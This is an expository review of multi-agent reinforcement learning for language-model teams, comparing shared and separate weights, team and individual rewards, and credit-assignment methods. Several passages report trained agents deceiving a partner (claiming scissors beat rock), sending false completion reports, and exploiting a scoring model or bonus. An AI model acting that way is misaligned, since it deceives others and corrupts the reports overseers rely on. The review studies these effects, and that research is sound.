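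As a result, the accuracy of first attempts fell from 47% to 40% while the team's accuracy rose from 48% to 75%. The team reward could have caused this. An agent working alone gets no reward for an unfinished answer, so training discourages it. In the loop, an unfinished first attempt gets the full reward if the team's final answer is right, which happened 60% of the time at step 220. The update then makes the generator more likely to leave a hard problem unfinished, as long as the evaluator sends it back. Sending it back is useful only because the generator can then finish the answer.

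This looks like a plan in which one turn gives up accuracy to help the team, but the generator also writes the later turns, so it is partly helping itself by using three turns as one long workspace. Zeng and colleagues ran several controls to measure how much of the gain came from the extra space and how much from each role.

| Mathematics accuracy | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained loop, separate adapters | 39.5 | 57.6 | 75.2 |
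| Same generator, fixed rule that retries unfinished answers | 34.3 | 60.4 | 74.9 |
| Single-agent model, same fixed rule | 33.3 | 55.9 | 73.3 |
| Single-agent model, one answer of up to 15,360 tokens | 34.6 | 56.4 | 76.3 |

At the two larger sizes, a one-line rule could replace the trained evaluator, and a single agent with a longer length limit did nearly as well as the team or slightly better. Training the generator clearly helped only at 1.7B, where the trained generator beat the single-agent model by 4.5 points under the same rule. Much of this joint strategy therefore serves to get around the length limit.

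The 0.6B team learned a different approach, in which the evaluator often wrote out the solution in its critique. In 344 of the 408 problems that the team recovered, the evaluator stated the correct answer before the generator did, compared with 34 of 503 at 4B. The small evaluator had taken over part of the generator's job, which a model concerned only with performing its assigned role well would have less reason to do. But the reward favoured any text that led to a correct final answer, so a habit of solving problems while checking them could explain this behaviour without any concern for the team's result.

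The shared teams moved towards the same strategy, but more slowly. At 1.7B, the shared team's later turns raised accuracy above that of its first attempts by 8.6 points at step 290 and 15.3 points at step 320. The team with separate adapters had already gained 20.8 points by step 260. At 4B, the gain was 7.5 points with a shared adapter and 35.5 with separate ones, at about the same step. At the last checkpoint sampled, the shared 4B evaluator was also still rejecting most correct first answers. It accepted 362 of 836, while the separate evaluator accepted 543 of 548.

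The likely reason is again that the roles contributed unequally to the gradient. In the shared 1.7B loop, the evaluator supplied 79% to 95% of the gradient, so the generator had little influence on the weights and was slow to learn when to stop. This explanation is an inference for the revision loop, because the researchers tested the reweighted loss only in the voting workflow. The shared teams had learned part of the strategy, so a single policy can evidently express it.

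### Other teams, other answers

Zhao, Hu and colleagues compared the same two arrangements in *Stronger-MAS*, where pairs of agents with different roles solve puzzles, plan routes, write programs and do mathematics. Their algorithm, AT-GRPO, compares only outputs that answer the same prompt. At each agent's turn, it samples four candidates, scores them against each other, and continues from the best one. Part of the reward is specific to each role, so these experiments don't test a pure team reward. The table gives accuracy on some of their tasks.

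| Task | 1.7B: shared | 1.7B: one per role | 8B: shared | 8B: one per role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route planning | 96.0 | 97.0 | 93.0 | 96.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 20.9 | 24.0 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 4.8 | 7.8 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 16.7 | 13.3 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 39.6 | 35.2 | 56.8 | 56.6 |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much the roles have in common. A coder and a tester do very different work, so they benefit from specializing. On mathematics, one agent reasons directly and the other writes code to compute the answer. Both tasks take reasoning, so each agent can learn from the other's data. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The 2024 AIME has 30 problems, so the shared policy's lead at 1.7B is one problem, and at 8B the separate policies lead by two. The shared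 policy's larger lead on OlympiadBench disappears at 8B.

Their route-planning experiments provide clearer evidence about coordination. One agent writes search code, and the other checks the result and gives the final list of moves. When the researchers trained the two 1.7B agents separately and then combined them, the pair solved 16% of the problems. Agents trained together solved 96% or 97%, whether or not they shared weights.

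Swapping the roles of the pair with separate policies cut accuracy from 96% to 6%. Each policy had learned a job that the other couldn't do. The drop is better evidence of these specialized skills than of the absence of a common aim. If both policies had learned to work for the team's result in any role, we might expect some of that to survive the swap, but an agent can't help its team in a role it has no skill in, and a 1.7B model has little general ability to fall back on.

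*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identifies a problem that affects both arrangements. The average reward of all attempts at a problem can be a poor baseline for a role that acts in only some of them. Suppose a team succeeds in six of eight attempts, and a reviser acts once in each of three attempts, two of which fail. The average reward is 0.75 overall but 0.33 in the attempts where the reviser acted. With the overall average as the baseline, the reviser's three advantages are +0.58, −1.73 and −1.73.

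A badly matched baseline makes the update larger and noisier. In the analysis of Feng and colleagues, the expected squared length of role k's gradient grows by roughly the factor

(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward over all attempts, and μₖ and σₖ are the same figures for the steps in which role k acted. For the reviser the factor is about 2.1. If each role uses its own mean and standard deviation, the factor becomes 1, and the reviser's advantages become +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71.

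This correction raised average accuracy by 5.6 points on mathematics and 15.2 points on search tasks compared with ordinary group-relative training, in experiments with both shared and separate models. Zeng and colleagues applied it to both their shared and separate teams, so a mismatched baseline can't explain the gap between them.

Feng and colleagues' training system lets engineers assign several roles to one model or give each role its own model. *UnityMAS-O* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) makes that assignment an explicit setting, a function φ that maps each role in the workflow to a model. All roles can share one set of weights, each role can have its own, or only related roles can share.

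Chen and colleagues used this setting to train a team of five roles that answers questions by searching for evidence over several rounds. They compared a team in which all roles shared one 3-billion-parameter model with a team that used four such models, where only the planner and answerer shared one. Both teams started at about 0.20 on a score from 0 to 1 that measures overlap with the correct answer. The shared model reached 0.522. The four models reached 0.529, and did so slightly sooner. In this case, sharing one model lowered the score very little and used a quarter of the parameters. The rewards differed between roles, so this is not a pure test of a team reward either.

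### Training debaters together without sharing weights

In *MAPoRL*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) trained language models to debate, with a separate adapter for each agent. Every agent answers a question, reads the others' answers and then answers again. A verifier model, trained to estimate whether a solution is correct, scores each answer. The reward for an answer combines its own score with the average score of all the agents' later answers. An agent can therefore lose reward if its answer misleads the others. Park and colleagues describe the agents' rewards as aligned but not fully identical.

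They also give a simple argument for training the agents together. In each turn of a game, an agent can contribute to a joint solution or work independently. Contributing earns R_col at first, and working independently earns more, R_ind. Once the agents have contributed enough, each earns R_syn, which is higher than both. Against a partner that contributes with a fixed probability π, in the simplest two-turn version, contributing is the better choice only if

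(R_syn − R_ind) × π ≥ R_ind − R_col

If the three rewards are 1, 0.6 and 0.3, the partner has to contribute at least 75% of the time, so an agent that trains with a partner who contributes 60% of the time learns to work independently. But if both agents already contribute every time, neither gains by stopping, so two agents that adapt to each other can settle on working together. In longer versions of the game, Park and colleagues found much more collaboration between jointly optimized agents than from an agent optimized against a fixed partner. They calculated the joint solution as an equilibrium and did not train agents to find it, so this result illustrates the incentive more than it predicts what training will do.

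*MAPoRL* reports that joint training also improved debates between actual language models, while training models individually was not enough. According to *Stronger-MAS*, the small model Phi-3-mini solved 65% of a set of school mathematics problems on its own, and debaters trained with MAPoRL solved 81%. An untrained pair using the same model, with one reasoner and one tool user, solved 84.4%, so a better workflow can help more than joint training.

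### Which coordination needs shared weights

In these experiments, agents with separate weights learned to retry unfinished work, to divide route planning between a programmer and a checker, and to improve each other's answers in a debate. They needed to train together, with a reward that depended on what their teammates did next, but they didn't need shared weights. So if a team of copies coordinates in the same way, that is no particular reason to think that sharing weights has given the model a collective aim.

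None of the comparisons showed a coordinated behaviour that only a shared policy could learn, but they used teams with a few fixed roles. Engineers can train a separate adapter only for a role they know in advance. Avalon-M1 has no fixed list of roles, so a shared policy is the natural way to train it. Shared weights might also help copies settle on a convention without discussing it, as they did in the game that rewarded matching actions. The teams in these comparisons could mostly rely on prompts and messages to coordinate instead.

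The size of the models also limits what we can infer. None had more than 8 billion parameters, and Zeng and colleagues stopped at 4 billion, where a single agent with more space to write could already roughly match the loop's gain. A much larger model might learn a new role from a few examples and lose less when roles share a gradient. It might also find joint strategies that these models could not.

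Zeng and colleagues ran each combination once, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between random seeds. Their two-point margin reflects variation between checkpoints of the same run, and differences between seeds can be much larger, as the StarCraft experiments showed. The advantage of separate adapters in the revision loop on mathematics is fairly convincing, because it was at least seven points at all three sizes. The gaps of two or three points elsewhere could easily reverse in a second run. The results for the reweighted loss and the merged optimizer steps are even less certain, because the researchers tested each in only one workflow at one size.

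## Rewarding each agent for itself or for the team

The comparisons of shared and separate policies mostly held the reward fixed. The reverse experiment keeps one policy for all the copies and varies whether each copy is rewarded for its own result or the team's. This adds or removes the cross terms in the update, which are the effects of each copy's actions on the other copies' returns. The choice of reward should therefore matter most where helping a teammate doesn't increase the helper's own reward.

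### Rewards that are partly shared

A reward can also lie between the two. OpenAI used such a blend for OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions of the computer game Dota 2 in 2019. Five copies of one network each controlled a hero, and copy i received

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

where ρᵢ is the copy's own reward and ρ̄ is the average over all five. OpenAI called τ the "team spirit". It started training with a low value and raised it towards 1. With a low τ, a copy's reward depends less on what its four teammates happen to do, so the copy gets a clearer signal while it is still learning basic skills such as fighting.

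In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this blend changes each agent's update on the shared probability of cooperating, p, to 2.5τ − 1 − p. Training ends in full defection if τ is below 0.4 and in full cooperation if it is above 0.8. Between those values, p settles at 2.5τ − 1, so copies trained with a team spirit of 0.6 would cooperate half the time.

In their 2019 hide-and-seek experiments, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI gave every member of a team the same reward. Each hider got 1 point while all the hiders were out of sight and lost 1 point if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers got the opposite. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls. One set of weights controlled both teams, so training rewarded the same network for opposite outcomes depending on which side it was playing. If that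 network had an aim, it was to help whichever team it was on.

### Larger teams can do worse

*Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2022) found that sharing a reward among more agents does not always produce more cooperation. The researchers used a game called Cleanup, which has six agents, an orchard and a polluted river. An agent earns 1 point for picking an apple and nothing for cleaning the river, but apples grow only if some agent cleans it. The researchers divided the six agents into teams, gave every agent the average reward of its team, and ran each division eight times.

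When every agent kept its own reward, the agents hardly cleaned the river and few apples grew. A single team of six did much better, but two teams of three and three teams of two did better still. The single team usually ended up with four cleaners and two pickers. When the six agents were split into smaller teams, they usually ended up with two cleaners and four pickers in total. Two cleaners were enough, so the single team would have earned more by dividing the work the same way, but training didn't find that division.

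The agents sometimes cooperated outside the team that shared their reward, too. In another experiment, 30 agents in teams of six played a prisoner's dilemma with changing partners, and each agent could see only which team its partner belonged to. Cooperating lowered an agent's own payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by 5. Cooperating with a partner from another team could only lower the agent's team reward in that round, but the agents learned to do it anyway. When cooperating raised the partner's payoff by only 2, they defected against other teams. Reciprocity may explain the cooperation between teams, since agents on other teams were also learning from how they were treated.

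Radke, Larson and colleagues, in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, explain why sharing rewards helps at first but hurts when a team grows too large. An agent without teammates gets no reward for cleaning the river. If it has teammates in the orchard, it gets a share of their apples, so training can reinforce cleaning. But in a very large team, one member's actions barely change the average reward. The researchers prove that the information in this reward about the agents' actions falls to zero as the team grows.

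In the simplest test, an agent has to visit one state before anyone can collect a reward in another. A lone agent reached 25.2% of the best possible reward and a team of two reached 66.5%, while larger teams strayed further from the best joint behaviour. In Cleanup, teams of two and four earned the most. With six agents, two of the three cleaners worked on the same stretch of river. Crowding may explain some of the decline in Cleanup, because the map stayed the same size as the team grew. The earlier comparison avoids this problem because it always had six agents.

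Each of these agents learned only from its own experience, and large teams should be less of a problem for copies that share weights. In the earlier example with a useful and a useless action, the variance of each separate network's update grew with team size, but with shared weights it stayed below 2 at any team size. That holds only if the same action is useful for every copy, so dividing the work between cleaners and pickers could still be hard to learn.

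### How s³ scores a team

In the best test of how the reward affects language-model teams, Jha and colleagues changed the reward while keeping the model, the problems and the amount of training the same. Each team has four copies of a small Qwen3 model with no assigned roles. A copy can message one teammate or all of them, and it decides when to read its inbox. It never sees its teammates' reasoning. The copies get random names in every attempt, so they can't learn a convention such as "agent 1 leads".

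The team reward is

R = S × (1 − 0.25 × min(1, tokens used / tokens allowed))

where S is 1 if at least one copy reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The tokens are totals for the whole team. A team that succeeds with half its allowance gets 0.875, and one that needs all of it gets 0.75. A failed team gets 0 however little it wrote, because charging for tokens after a failure would reward teams for giving up early.

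When a team of four copies is rewarded for its best result, three of them can pass on what they know and stop, and the team still earns the full reward if the fourth gets the answer. With an average, one correct copy would earn the team only a quarter of the full reward, so each copy would have to get the answer itself or be persuaded of it by a teammate. A sum would favour larger teams.

A team's advantage is again its distance, in standard deviations, from the average reward of eight attempts. If four teams succeed with a reward of 0.9 and four fail, the advantages are +1 and −1. They are the same later in training if all eight succeed, four with 0.95 and four with 0.9. So once the copies succeed reliably, the entire update rewards using fewer tokens, as strongly as it once rewarded success.

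### Sharing numbers

In the first task, the copies have to combine their private numbers, here between 1 and 99, into one ordered list. Jha and colleagues trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters for 200 updates, using 256 teams per update. In one control, each copy earned a reward only if its own list was correct. In another, the model learned to imitate its own successful teams. The table gives success on 32 problems held out of training, averaged over six evaluation seeds.

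| Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 1.6% | 93.2% |
| Individual reward | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Imitating successful teams | 1.6% | 34.9% |

The team reward produced a simple routine. Early in training, about half of the teams had a copy that never sent its number. By the end, every copy broadcast exactly once in about 80% of teams, and only 0.4% of copies read their inbox before sending.

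Under individual rewards, the share of copies that read before sending rose instead, to 48%, and many copies never sent anything. Jha and colleagues describe this as a social dilemma. All four copies would do better if everyone shared, but a copy's own number helps only its teammates.

In training, staying silent helped the silent copy but hurt its team. Late in the individual-reward run, silent copies were correct 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for copies that sent messages. Attempts by teams with a silent copy succeeded 6.1 points less often than other attempts at the same problem. The same pattern appeared early in the team-reward run. An individual reward therefore reinforces silence because the silent copy does better than its teammates, and a team reward discourages it because the team does worse than other teams.

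The task gets harder with more copies than in training because each additional copy has another number to send. If each transfer to a particular copy succeeds 95% of the time, that copy gets all the numbers 86% of the time in a team of four but only 46% of the time in a team of sixteen. The model trained on the team reward led the one trained on individual rewards by 85 points with six copies, 55 with eight and 18 with twelve. With sixteen, every method did poorly. The copies' routine works well in teams somewhat larger than the one they trained in, but it doesn't scale indefinitely.

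### Searching for an exit

The second task is a search that any copy could complete alone. Each copy explores its own version of the same tree of 391 rooms, with three doors at every junction and one exit among 27 dead ends. A full search can take 780 moves, usually more than a copy can make within its limit of 8,192 tokens. Messages help because copies can claim different branches and report the ones they have finished.

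The researchers used a model with 1.7 billion parameters for this task. They first trained it to imitate scripted explorers that claimed and reported branches. They also trained a solo model on matched demonstrations without messages, then rewarded it for finding the exit alone. Each update used 16 problems. The solo model attempted each problem 32 times, and the team model attempted each one eight times with four copies, so both generated 512 individual runs per update with the same token allowance. The researchers then ran four independent copies of the solo model and counted a success if any copy found the exit.

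| Training | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward, with messages | 84.9% | 89.6% |
| Individual reward, with messages | 84.9% | 90.6% |
| Team reward, without messages | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| Solo model, best of four | 81.8% | 80.2% |

Here the individual reward worked as well as the team reward. Jha and colleagues expected this, because any copy can reach the exit and so can benefit from its teammates' reports. They say this task lacks the number task's conflict of interest. That seems slightly too strong, because the episode ends when the first copy reaches the exit and only that copy gets the individual reward, so telling a rival which branches are empty can help the rival win. The demonstrations had already taught the copies to make such reports, and 200 updates may have been too few to remove the habit.

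Removing messages lowered performance by 19 points, but not all of that drop reflects the value of communication. Every copy sees the doors in the same order, and copies without messages tended to choose the first one, so they often failed when the exit was behind the third. The independently trained solo copies chose each of the three doors about equally often, and four of them did ten points better than the silent team. Like the two taxis without labels, copies that can't communicate have to randomize to spread out. The team reward favours randomizing, but over all of training the silent team's success with exits behind the third door rose only from 45% to 52%.

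The comparison with the solo model is therefore a better measure of what the team gained. The table gives the team model's lead for different numbers of copies.

| Copies | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in percentage points | −8.3 | 4.7 | 9.4 | 7.3 | 0.5 | −1.6 | 0.0 |

The 9.4-point lead with four copies was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for making two such comparisons, but the lead with six copies still was. With eight or more, independent copies almost always find the exit, which leaves little for communication to improve. About a third of the lead with four copies existed before reinforcement learning. Without the demonstrations, the team had no advantage, with 13.5% success compared with 15.1% for the solo model.

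Jha and colleagues ran each training condition only once. They used six seeds to repeat the evaluation of a finished model, so the error bars don't include variation between training runs. This hardly matters for the 81-point gap between the two rewards in the number task, especially since the records show how the gap developed. But in the search task, a second training run could easily change a lead of seven or nine points.

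### Language models in social dilemmas

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) chose games that put the copies in conflict, which the number task wasn't designed to do. They wanted to find out whether language models, which start with human-like habits of cooperation, would still learn to defect. Their models trained against the latest version of themselves, with each player rewarded only for its own payoff.

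The experiments used three two-player games, each lasting several rounds. The first is a repeated prisoner's dilemma with its name removed and its two actions labelled A and B. In the second, the players divide hats, books and balls, and both know what each item is worth to the other. The third, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. In every round, each player gets a private rock, paper or scissors hand. A coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages, then each proposes how many of ten coins to take. If they ask for more than ten in total, they get coins in proportion to their requests.

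If both players ask for everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. If the player with the winning hand gets all the coins, they are worth 100 to that player and the other gets nothing, for an average of 50. The winning hand changes between rounds, so both players do better over time if each lets the other take the coins when holding the losing hand.

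Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all ended up greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma they began with some cooperation and lost it during training. In the second game they asked for as much as possible of every item, including items that were worth more to the other player. In Trust-and-Split they told each other honestly which hand they had and then asked for all the coins. So copies of a language model learn to defect against each other when each one gets its own reward, as the individual-reward update predicts.

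Greedy training also taught a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to exploit a different model, gpt-oss-120b, which wasn't being trained and used little reasoning. Sometimes the Qwen model claimed that scissors beat rock, and gpt-oss-120b accepted this and asked for fewer coins.

Piche and colleagues then gave both players the sum of their payoffs. They also tested a third method, Advantage Alignment, which replaces a player's advantage in round t with

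A¹ₜ + βγ × A²ₜ × (sum over earlier rounds k of γ^(t−k) × A¹ₖ)

where A¹ is the player's own advantage, A² is its partner's, β sets the strength of the added term, and γ gives less weight to rounds longer ago. Like a team reward, this adds the partner's interest to the update, but its weight depends on how well the player has been doing. If the partner has treated it well, the update favours actions that help the partner. If it has been doing badly, the update favours actions that hurt the partner.

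The table gives the average payoff per round in Trust-and-Split, over eight training runs of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| First player | Second player | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reward | Individual reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed reward | Summed reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed reward | Individual reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
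| Advantage Alignment | Individual reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Models trained on the sum earn nearly the maximum payoff when paired with each other but do very badly against a greedy partner. Models trained with Advantage Alignment give up some of the joint payoff, but greedy partners can barely exploit them. These models also take some advantage of partners that always cooperate. The averages make the method look more reliable than it is, because two of its eight runs produced greedy models. With a model from another family, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text.

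### Why the finished model's aim stays open

The experimental results agree well with the algebra of the training target. When helping teammates lowered a copy's own reward or left it unchanged, training on the team reward produced help and training on the individual reward removed it. In the search task, where messages were often useful to everyone, the two rewards led to about the same success. It is much harder to tell from this behaviour what the trained copies were trying to do.

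The silent copies of the 0.6-billion-parameter model in the number task, for example, showed little sign of a selfish aim, even though they behaved like free riders. Jha and colleagues searched their written reasoning and found that they mentioned reward or credit in only 1% of turns and planned to send their number in 47%. Many had begun with a long stretch of reasoning, received a teammate's message before sending anything, and then spent their remaining turns on the inbox. Late in the individual-reward run, 54% of the copies interrupted in this way never sent their number, compared with 16% of the others. The reward could reinforce this pattern without any copy planning to exploit its teammates. This evidence is limited, however, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives its behaviour.

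The successful teams may not have had a collective aim either. By the end of training, 95% of their messages fit five templates, and the median copy wrote 65 words of reasoning before its first action, down from at least 700. When a copy misstated its own number, a quarter of the time it wrote "forty-two", the number in the prompt's example message. A rule such as "send your number, wait for everyone else's, then answer" would explain all of this, including the success with six or eight copies.

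The prompt makes the result harder to interpret. Jha and colleagues used the same prompt in both runs, telling every copy that the team shared one reward and instructing it to share its number. In the individual-reward run, training gradually overrode that instruction. In the team-reward run, the instruction and the reward both favored sharing, so we can't tell whether a copy sent its number to follow the prompt, to earn reward, or to help the team succeed. One useful test would be to give the team-trained model a prompt saying that each copy's reward depends only on its own list. A copy seeking reward would then have less reason to send its number, while a copy trying to help the team would still send it.

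In the search task, copies trained on the team reward still did some things that hurt the team. They sometimes reported a branch as empty after seeing half of it or less. About 13% of those reports were false, and most of the false ones still claimed that the sender had checked every door, a phrase from the scripted demonstrations. Teams in which someone read a false report about the exit's branch succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 89% for the others. A copy working for the team's success would have a strong reason to check before reporting, unless it had lost track of where it had been. Training reduced the share of teams with a false report only from 12% to 10%. Every token in a successful team gets the same advantage, so training also reinforced false reports that happened to do no harm.

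The models trained on summed payoffs provide somewhat better evidence about aims, because Piche and colleagues tested them with a partner they hadn't trained with. A model that cared only about its own payoff, and cooperated because it expected its copy to do the same, should stop cooperating when it meets a greedy partner. Both players see each other's hands and proposals after every round. Asking for all the coins would have earned the models 27.5, but they earned only 17.5. Self-interest is therefore an unlikely explanation for their cooperation, unless they failed to notice what their partner was doing.

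A model that maximized the pair's total would also let itself be exploited, so this may not be a failure to cooperate intelligently. If it gives the coins to a greedy partner who has the winning hand, the two get 100 in total, compared with 55 if it claims all the coins too. The pair's total was about 68, higher than the 55 that two greedy players get. But a habit of giving way to the winning hand would produce much the same result. The researchers could test which explanation is right by making coins worth more to the losing hand. A model that maximized the total would then give the coins to the losing hand, while a model with the habit would still give them to the winning hand.

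## Whether one team score can teach every copy

In Jha and colleagues' search task, copies that sent false reports still got a positive advantage whenever their team found the exit. Any method that gives a whole team one score has this problem. Training reinforces what a copy did when its teammates succeed, even if it did nothing or made the work worse, and makes excellent work less likely when the others fail. The objection is that a team score contains too little information about each copy to teach it much, let alone to give it a collective aim.

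### How the noise grows with the team

In the earlier example, each copy chooses at random between a useful action, which adds 1 to the team's score, and a useless one, which here means doing nothing. With n copies in the team, the total that one copy's teammates add to the score has a standard deviation of √(n − 1)/2.

| Copies in the team | Standard deviation of the teammates' total | How often an idle copy gets a positive advantage | Attempts needed to estimate one copy's effect with a standard error of 0.25 |
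|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.71 | 25% | 32 |
| 9 | 1.41 | 36% | 128 |
| 101 | 5.00 | 46% | 1,600 |

With 101 copies, training reinforces an idle copy almost as often as it discourages one. But a team of any size scores 1 point less when a given copy is idle, so these errors average out over enough attempts and training makes idling less likely. The objection is therefore mainly about how much data training needs. Pooling the copies' experience on shared weights reduces that amount, though by less for a behaviour that only one role needs.

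Single-agent training already has a version of this problem, since group-relative methods give every token in a long attempt the same advantage, even the tokens of useless steps. Zarov and colleagues ask whether a model can still learn from this signal when the attempt also involves several agents. They point out that in cooperative games, agents trained on the team reward alone have performed as well as agents trained with methods built for credit assignment.

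### Free-riding without a private gain

A free-rider benefits from work that others do. Free-riding is tempting when the work places a burden on whoever does it, such as the effort a worker saves by leaving a job to colleagues. Under a pure team reward, no copy bears a burden of its own, so a copy that idles gains nothing its teammates don't also gain. The silent copies in the number-sharing task appeared under individual rewards, where silence did help the silent copy.

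A copy can still stay idle under a team reward. If the score is the best result in the team and three copies reliably solve the problem, a fourth adds nothing, so the reward doesn't train it to contribute. The idle copy wastes computation but doesn't lower the score.

A more harmful case occurs when a copy isn't yet good at helping. Suppose a lead working alone succeeds 60% of the time, and an unpracticed helper lowers this to 50%, but with practice would raise it to 80%. Early updates make the helper contribute less, so it never gets that practice. Researchers call this the lazy agent problem. More data doesn't solve it, because the early updates correctly increase the team's return but lead to a poor local optimum.

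### Rewarding a copy's marginal contribution

The classical remedy for the noise is the counterfactual baseline, which Jakob Foerster and co-authors introduced in 2018 and tested on StarCraft battles. It compares the team's expected return with what the team would have got, on average, if one agent had chosen again and the others had acted as they did:

Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ over a′ of π(a′ | oᵢ) × Q(s, a with aᵢ replaced by a′)

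Here Q(s, a) is the expected team return when the agents take the joint action a in state s. In the team of nine, suppose one copy idles while six of its eight teammates contribute. The team scores 6, which is above its average of 4.5, so ordinary training reinforces the idling. With the teammates' choices held fixed, the team would score 6 if the copy idled and 7 if it contributed, an average of 6.5. The counterfactual advantage of idling is therefore 6 − 6.5 = −0.5, and it would be the same whatever the teammates did.

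Training with this correction still pushes each copy to increase the team's return. The baseline depends on the state and the teammates' actions but not on the copy's own action, so subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged, just as subtracting a baseline fixed in advance would.

The same is true if each copy's reward is its marginal contribution, which is the team's score minus the score with that copy's action replaced by a fixed default. In the prisoner's dilemma with defection as the default, cooperating contributes 1 if the other copy cooperates (a total of 6 instead of 5) and 3 if the other copy defects (5 instead of 2). Defecting contributes 0. When both copies cooperate half the time, the average update is +2 for each copy and +4 on their shared probability, as under the summed reward.

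The result depends on multiplying each contribution only by that copy's own log-derivatives, and on correctly estimating what the team would have scored had the copy acted differently. Foerster's method trains a second network to estimate Q and uses that estimate in place of the actual return, so errors in it can push the update in the wrong direction. The alternative score is also very hard to estimate in a language-model team, because a copy could have written countless other messages and its teammates would have replied differently to each. Rerunning the task without each of eight specialists would take eight extra runs per attempt. Current systems use substitutes that need less computation, some of which change the training target.

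### Scoring subtasks and reports

Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, train one model whose copies can hand subtasks to new copies, which can delegate further. Each copy's reward is

R = success on its own task + λ × average success of the copies it launched

The update multiplies a copy's actions by that copy's own R, so it ignores how a subagent's work affects its parent's result. The λ term only partly accounts for how a parent's choices affect its subagents. This is close to giving each copy an individual reward while all copies share weights. A subagent that correctly answers a badly chosen question gets full reward, and only the root copy, which holds the original task, gets a reward for the outcome the user asked for.

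The researchers compared this with giving every subagent the root's reward, using a crafting game in which a program can check each subtask. They also tested weighting the trajectories so that each level of delegation has the same total weight. With one root, four subagents and twenty sub-subagents, this raises the root's share of the total weight from 4% to a third. The table gives success rates after 100 training steps.

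| | Each copy scored on its own task | Root's reward given to every copy |
|---|---|---|
| Levels weighted equally | 89% | 79% |
| No weighting | 75% | 61% |

The model learned faster from local scores, as we would expect from the noise calculation, but it still reached 79% with a single score. The game also favours local scores, because a correctly made ingredient usually helps to make the final item. Research subtasks may be less closely connected to the final answer.

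A local reward can diverge from the team's result. Gandhi and colleagues made a small change to the bonus, rewarding a copy for the number of successful subagents instead of their success rate. The copy then launched many subagents on easy, unnecessary subtasks, and success on the main tasks fell sharply after step 40.

*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) keeps a binary team reward and uses a judge model's labels only to route the team's advantage. The judge sees a subagent's instructions, report and evidence, along with the question and its reference answer, but not the main agent's final response. If a system of this kind passed credit for success only to reports labelled useful, a report labelled useless would get no credit for a good final answer. But the label depends on the copy's own action, so it is not a baseline, and a judge with the wrong criteria for usefulness could turn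 the update away from improving the team's return.

Li, Ren and Yan (2026), in *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*, may have seen something like this with a coach model that scores every action from 0 to 10. They trained three agents with separate weights to prepare data, build a predictive model and submit its predictions. If the last agent can't find a file, the coach gives the low score to the agent that should have saved it. But the coach also gave scores up to 1.8 points higher when the task was to predict a quantity rather than a category. Between epochs 11 and 21, success on the category tasks fell from 56.2% to 43.8%, while success on the quantity tasks stayed at 87.5%. Li and colleagues suspect that the agents exploited the coach's preference. With only six held-out tasks, the drop could also be due to chance.

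*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), a later extension of the recursive method, also trains the shared policy to write the scoring rubrics. It rewards the policy for rubrics that rank attempts in the same order as verified outcomes do, which should make this kind of drift less likely.

### Training the planner and freezing the rest

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 trains only one learner, so it doesn't have to divide credit between several. An orchestrator splits the task and launches subagents, which run on fixed earlier checkpoints. Training treats their reports as observations, like search results, and updates only the orchestrator. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) gives two reasons for this design. Training can be unstable, and credit is ambiguous because whether the final answer is correct doesn't show how well each subagent worked. *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025) instead trains a separate subagent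 model on its own reward, with a frozen subagent as a baseline.

The orchestrator's reward is

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

where r_perf scores the final result. The first bonus pays for launching subagents. Without it, the orchestrator can settle into doing everything itself, much like the lead whose helper never gets to practise. The second bonus pays for finished subtasks, to discourage launching subagents that have no real work. Both weights shrink to zero during training, so the final target is the task's outcome.

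K2.5 also limits the length of the longest chain of work. If the orchestrator takes one step and then three subagents take 10, 12 and 30 steps in parallel, the longest chain is 31 steps. Dividing the subagents' 52 steps evenly would shorten it to 19. On broad searches, the swarm raised an accuracy score for individual items from 72.8% with a single agent to 79.0%, and cut waiting time by a factor of up to 4.5. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), K2.5 can use up to 100 subagents.

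This arrangement trains only the orchestrator on the team reward. A frozen subagent can't learn to drop its own subtask when a teammate needs help more. If engineers later used the orchestrator's weights for subagents too, those copies would inherit whatever the training had changed, but they would not have been rewarded in this stage for acting as good subagents.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes preliminary experiments with a looser team. A lead creates named teammates, each starting either fresh or with a snapshot of the lead's history. They exchange messages, claim work on a task board and edit the same files, so every edit is immediately visible to the others. Credit would be particularly hard to assign in this setup, because one teammate's mistake may first show up as an error in another's work. The harness could run with trained or frozen teammates, so it doesn't determine which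 copies are trained on the team reward.

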